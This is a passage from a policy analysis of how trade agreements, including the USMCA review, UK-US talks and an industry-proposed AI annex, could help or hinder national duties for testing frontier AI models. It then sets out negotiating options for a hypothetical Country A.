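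The agreement also contains the best precedent so far for a promise to legislate. Malaysia must ban imports made with forced labour within two years of the agreement's entry into force, and it accepted this obligation because the United States wanted it. A smaller country than the United States would have to offer more in return for such a promise.

A signature obtained under pressure may also be worth less. A month after Malaysia signed the agreement, its digital minister described it to Parliament as non-binding, according to The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025). However, the agreement uses "shall" throughout, and CCIA classes it as binding.

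USTR (2026) published its annual report on foreign trade barriers on 31 March and presented the reciprocal agreements as a way to remove them. CCIA's (2026) list of digital barriers from the report includes digital taxes, special rules for large platforms, data localisation and payments to news publishers, but not safety testing of frontier models. The report's coverage of AI is about sales. Its chapter on South Korea has a new section on American companies' exclusion from contracts for AI infrastructure, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026). A's testing law might escape attention at first, but a threshold that applied mostly to American companies would resemble the platform rules that Washington already opposes.

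### Britain's talks with Washington

The Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025 commits the United Kingdom and the United States to negotiate digital trade rules. A separate memorandum, the Tech Prosperity Deal, covers joint AI research, exports of AI models and common standards. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes how the second deal fell apart almost immediately over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but those on the digital tax and online safety were still stalled in late October.

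Britain's digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and marketplaces earn from British users. The United States has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries with such taxes. In August Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). CCIA's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, calls action on the tax the likely "first precondition for a serious deal".

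AI safety is a side issue in these talks, but the source-code rule could affect it. AFTINET's *New analysis shows the UK-US Digital Trade Agreement puts Big Tech regulation* describes a report in which the Trade Justice Movement, a British coalition, warns that American-style rules would make it much harder to require safety tests and audits of AI companies. CCIA's *UK trade with the US* (2026), submitted as evidence to Parliament, argues instead that such a rule "does not preclude robust testing" because evaluators can work without source code.

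CCIA is mostly right about source code, but its proposals for USMCA would also ban governments from demanding disclosure of model weights. If a tribunal read both bans broadly, a government could examine a model only by prompting it and through whatever other access the developer chose to offer.

Britain wants to lead on AI safety and also wants American investment. Its AI Security Institute depends on the cooperation of developers, many of them American, because it has no legal power over them. That gives British negotiators a reason to avoid a fight over compulsory testing, even though Britain has some of the best testers.

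### The USMCA review

USMCA requires its members to decide after six years whether to extend it. On 1 July 2026 Canada and Mexico supported a 16-year extension, but the United States declined to renew the agreement "in its current form", according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The agreement stays in force until July 2036, with a review every year. The three heads of government can extend it at any time by confirming in writing that they want to.

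Each review is a chance to propose an AI clause, but negotiators have had larger disputes to settle. The first two rounds between the United States and Mexico dealt with subjects such as cars, steel, farming, labour and economic security, and White & Case lists no digital item. By July, Canada had not begun detailed talks on a text. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that by November the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. Canada will probably use most of its bargaining power on that tariff.

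### The industry's AI annex

In its comments to the US Trade Representative in November 2025, CCIA (2025) asked governments to leave USMCA's digital chapter unchanged and add a separate annex on AI. The annex would set up a forum and commit the three countries to nine things.

| Proposed item | Likely effect on the three duties |
|---|---|
| Forum on AI policy and risk | Could carry work on test methods |
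| No mandatory disclosure of weights as a condition for marketing an AI application | Could block the deeper parts of testing |
| No preference for open or closed models in policy recommendations | None |
| Risk-based rules, without "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of users or computation | Threatens all three, because the threshold determines which developers they cover |
| Separate treatment of developers and deployers | None, since the draft covers only developers |
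| Copyright exceptions for training | None |
| Use of industry consensus standards, where available | Could limit the institute's choice of tests |
| Mutual recognition of conformity assessment | Could carry the testing duty |
| Sharing of public test results where no standards exist | Could carry findings between institutes |
| Confirmation that the existing chapters apply to AI | Keeps the source-code and data rules in play |

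The annex would not require a developer to publish a safety framework or report an incident. It could help with testing, but only after the items on weights and thresholds are changed.

The proposal bans mandatory "disclosure" of weights, while USMCA's source-code article bans requirements for "transfer of, or access to" code. Because "disclosure" is narrower, A could argue that letting an evaluator examine weights on the developer's machine, without taking a copy, is not disclosure. The proposal also covers only conditions for marketing, so it would not apply to tests of models that a company uses internally.

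Like the suggested side letter on model weights, the item implies that the current source-code article does not clearly protect weights. CCIA could answer that it only wants to remove doubt, but it would then at least be admitting that some doubt exists.

CCIA objects to arbitrary thresholds that "disadvantage specific suppliers". A could reply, as it would at the WTO, that its threshold applies equally to its own developers. B could say that any exact figure is arbitrary, because a model trained with 1.01 × 10^26 operations is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.99 × 10^26. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, but governments need to draw a line somewhere.

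The item on recognition does not specify who must do the test or what makes a tester competent. Without the prior assessments that the medicines arrangement required, A might have to accept a weak test because it was done in B.

The item on shared results is better for A. Standards for testing frontier models are mostly missing, so the commitment would apply immediately. It would require public authorities to share their own findings, which goes further than the EU–Korea promise to exchange information on regulation. But the item doesn't mention confidentiality, and the institutes would need rules on classified tests and trade secrets before they could use it.

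A could offer to accept the annex with two of its items rewritten.

> *Illustration.* No Party shall require a developer to hand over a copy of a model's weights as a condition of selling an AI service. Examining weights on machines that the developer controls is not a disclosure. A Party may use a training computation threshold if it applies it equally to domestic and foreign developers and reviews it every year.

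### Could the annex bind California?

The annex could affect California's law indirectly. It would commit the three national governments, and under international law a national government is generally responsible for what its states and provinces do. Canada or Mexico could therefore complain that California's threshold of 10^26 operations was arbitrary. The threshold is the part of the law most open to challenge, because the law does not require developers to disclose weights.

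A panel ruling against the United States would not cancel the state's law. Under the American statute that implements USMCA, only the federal government, not a company, can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaking the agreement.

The federal government would normally have little reason to sue California on behalf of a Canadian developer. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order under which a Justice Department task force can challenge state AI laws, as Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* points out. The annex might give that task force another argument, whose strength would depend partly on whether Congress had approved the annex. If the three governments want to leave state laws alone, they should say so in the text.

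### Have governments taken it up?

There is no public sign that any of the three governments has adopted the annex. Rahimian Bajgiran writes in Policy Options that CCIA's filing is "not U.S. government policy", but refers to the annex in the closing argument as a U.S. proposal.

Rahimian Bajgiran's evidence is that the US Trade Representative's March report described Canadian plans for a "sovereign cloud" much as CCIA had. This shows that the government and industry agree about cloud computing, but they could have reached that view separately, and their agreement is little evidence of the government's position on weights or thresholds. A negotiator should treat the annex as a good guide to what American companies want and prepare for Washington to propose it, but should not quote it as Washington's position.

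### Critics and defenders of the digital chapter

Seventeen Members of Congress (2025) asked the US Trade Representative to delete the source-code article. They argue that outside auditors of AI generally need source code and that WTO rules on trade secrets already protect companies. The first point is weaker for frontier models, but deletion would also end the argument about weights.

Two of their other requests would help A more than they seem to have noticed:

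- They would state that equal treatment of domestic and foreign digital products is not discrimination merely because it affects foreign ones more. That would make it easier to defend a computation threshold that catches mostly foreign developers.
- They would presume that a restriction on data flows meets the public-policy exception unless someone shows otherwise. They cite a Public Citizen count in which governments succeeded with the WTO's general exceptions in only two of 48 cases. If that count is even roughly right, reversing the burden of proof would be worth more to A than another sentence affirming its right to regulate.

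Public Citizen objects to the annex itself, arguing that auditors need information about weights to find security holes, check developers' claims and detect dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. This is a good argument for giving auditors access, but not for publishing the weights or even giving the government a copy. The draft's compromise, in which evaluators work on the developer's machines, would meet most of both sides' concerns.

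Rahimian Bajgiran wants Canadian regulators to have the right to audit defined kinds of AI system on a schedule, without waiting for a complaint. That would solve the problem with the word "specific" in USMCA's exception. But the proposed right is for labour and consumer protection, and testing whether a system could help someone make biological weapons would not obviously fit. Canada would also have trouble asking its partners to match a Canadian safety law, because it entered the review without one in force after its proposed AI act lapsed in January 2025.

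The chapter's defenders oppose new exceptions but are open to some AI provisions. CSIS would attach a side letter on AI without reopening the digital chapter. The letter could include common definitions of risk, "mutual recognition of safety standards" and a permanent working group. ITIF would widen the chapter to cover AI and security, including export controls. Neither group asks governments to impose new duties on developers, and mutual recognition would accomplish little if one country had no safety standards.

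CCIA and CSIS both support recognition and regular meetings, and the critics want governments to be able to examine models. A side letter that let regulators examine models on the developer's machines and recognised competent testers might attract some support from both camps. The published framework and incident reports would be harder to include, because none of these groups has asked for them.

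### What other governments want

The European Union mainly wants to protect its own laws. Geist reports that its negotiating directives for the Canadian agreement covered the same subjects as its earlier digital agreements and ruled out bargaining over personal data protection. A could probably persuade the EU to protect both sides' right to test models. Getting it to promise never to weaken its AI Act would be harder, since the Commission has already proposed changes to the Act.

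Singapore depends on trade and has used digital agreements to make different countries' systems work together. It has few domestic developers to protect and has helped lead joint testing of AI agents. It would be a useful partner for drafting common test methods and a recognition annex. But its agreements have spread quickly, partly because their AI articles require so little, and a strict duty might deter the countries Singapore wants to attract.

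China applied to join DEPA in 2021. Given its complaints at the WTO about the EU's AI Act, it would probably object to the scope and depth of A's tests. DEPA's members could ask for stronger AI terms as a condition of joining, since an applicant has more reason to make concessions than an existing member. China accepted extra obligations when it joined the WTO in 2001. But DEPA's current members would have trouble demanding a safety duty that they had not accepted themselves.

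Many other governments mostly sign texts that others have written. They usually care more about tariffs, investment and help building their institutions than about frontier AI. Some will accept an AI clause easily because they have no frontier developer to regulate. But they may also have promised Washington not to discriminate against American digital services, so a clause that seems to place no burden on them could lead to a dispute with the United States.

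### The countries that host developers

A promise to legislate matters most in countries where companies train frontier models. Suppose there are ten such companies, six in the United States, three in China and one in B. A could sign agreements with 30 other countries without reaching any unreleased model in a developer's own offices. An agreement with B would reach one company, and an agreement with the United States would reach six.

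The 30 agreements could also stop the countries that sign them from challenging A's tests, and a large group of customers might persuade developers to follow one set of rules everywhere. Some of the countries may also have data centres that store model weights, and the draft covers those data centres if a developer runs a model there. But A should not use the number of signatures to measure how much risk it has reduced.

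The host countries are also the hardest to persuade. American trade negotiators can't promise a national safety law that Congress hasn't passed, though they could agree to recognition, shared test results or a channel for incident reports. If Congress does pass a law, A should ask the United States to commit to keeping it. Until then, B is the more realistic target for a full set of duties.

### What Country A could offer

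B's government will want to know what its developer and its other exporters get in return. A could offer:

1. **Faster access to A's market.** Suppose B's developer earns $365 million a year in A, or $1 million a day. If a separate test in A delays a new model by 30 days, up to $30 million of sales come a month late. The real loss is smaller because customers can keep using the old model. Accepting B's test would remove most of the delay.
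2. **Help with testing.** A could train B's testers, lend them staff and pay part of the cost of a new institute. This also makes B's results more trustworthy, so A gets something for its money.
3. **Protection for the developer's secrets.** A could accept a source-code article with an exception for safety tests, and promise that its evaluators will take no copies.
4. **Electricity or computing capacity.** Rahimian Bajgiran wants Canadian provinces to be able to attach data-governance conditions when they supply power to data centres. A could similarly offer B's developer scarce capacity on condition that it meets the safety duties. Such conditions need checking against the data-location rules.
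5. **Lower tariffs on other goods.** This requires a general trade agreement, but it gives B's farmers or car makers a reason to support the deal.

Recognition is probably the best offer to start with, because American industry is already asking for it and B's developer may want it too. A should save tariff cuts for the testing duty, which requires B to build an institution as well as pass a law. Before making any offer, A should also ask what B has promised Washington, because the threat of an American tariff may outweigh all of these offers.

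A large country could use threats instead. The reciprocal agreements show that threats can produce written commitments quickly. But a frontier safety duty depends on B's officials investigating carefully and passing on bad news about a domestic company. Officials who resent the duty can do this badly without openly breaking the agreement.

### Should trade ministries write AI rules?

Critics say that trade talks are secret and slow, and that the people who run them don't understand AI. Each complaint has some force.

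Secrecy limits who can influence a digital trade agreement. The EU and Canada have finished negotiating theirs but have not yet published it. By the time legislators and outside experts can read such a text, they can usually only accept or reject it. Companies with offices in Washington are better placed to influence it earlier.

The US Trade Representative asked for public comments before the USMCA review, so Public Citizen could read and answer the industry's proposals. A could similarly publish its draft clauses before talks begin, while keeping its fallback positions and tariff offers private. The clauses are based on A's own public law, so publishing them would give away little, and AI researchers could find mistakes while there was still time to fix them.

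Negotiators wrote USMCA's digital chapter in 2018, before companies sold generative AI, and haven't updated it since. Tariff pressure can speed up talks, but it doesn't help anyone choose a good test for a model. This is another reason to keep test methods in an annex that AI officials can amend.

Jones and colleagues make a more serious version of this objection in their policy brief. They argue that nobody yet knows what effective audits of complex AI systems will look like or how much developers will have to disclose, so treaties should avoid fixing an approach that could obstruct regulation later. Their argument is about source-code bans, but it also applies to A's draft. If the treaty required 30 days of testing by a method that proved useless, A and B would both still have to use it. That is a good reason to write the duty broadly and let either country go further.

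**Expertise.** Trade officials often negotiate about laws that other departments run. CCIA's evidence to the British Parliament lists American complaints that fall mainly to the Treasury, the competition authority, the Home Office, the communications regulator and the technology department, rather than to the trade department that leads the talks. A trade ministry could easily give up access to model weights in exchange for a tariff cut without realising how much testing depends on that access.

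A's testing institute should have a seat in the negotiations and should have to approve any change to the annexes on testing and incidents. The usual approach is only to consult experts, whose advice may come too late or be ignored. The medicines arrangement is a good model because drug regulators assessed each other's inspectorates themselves. B should send its own AI officials too, and if it has none, it may not be able to carry out the agreement.
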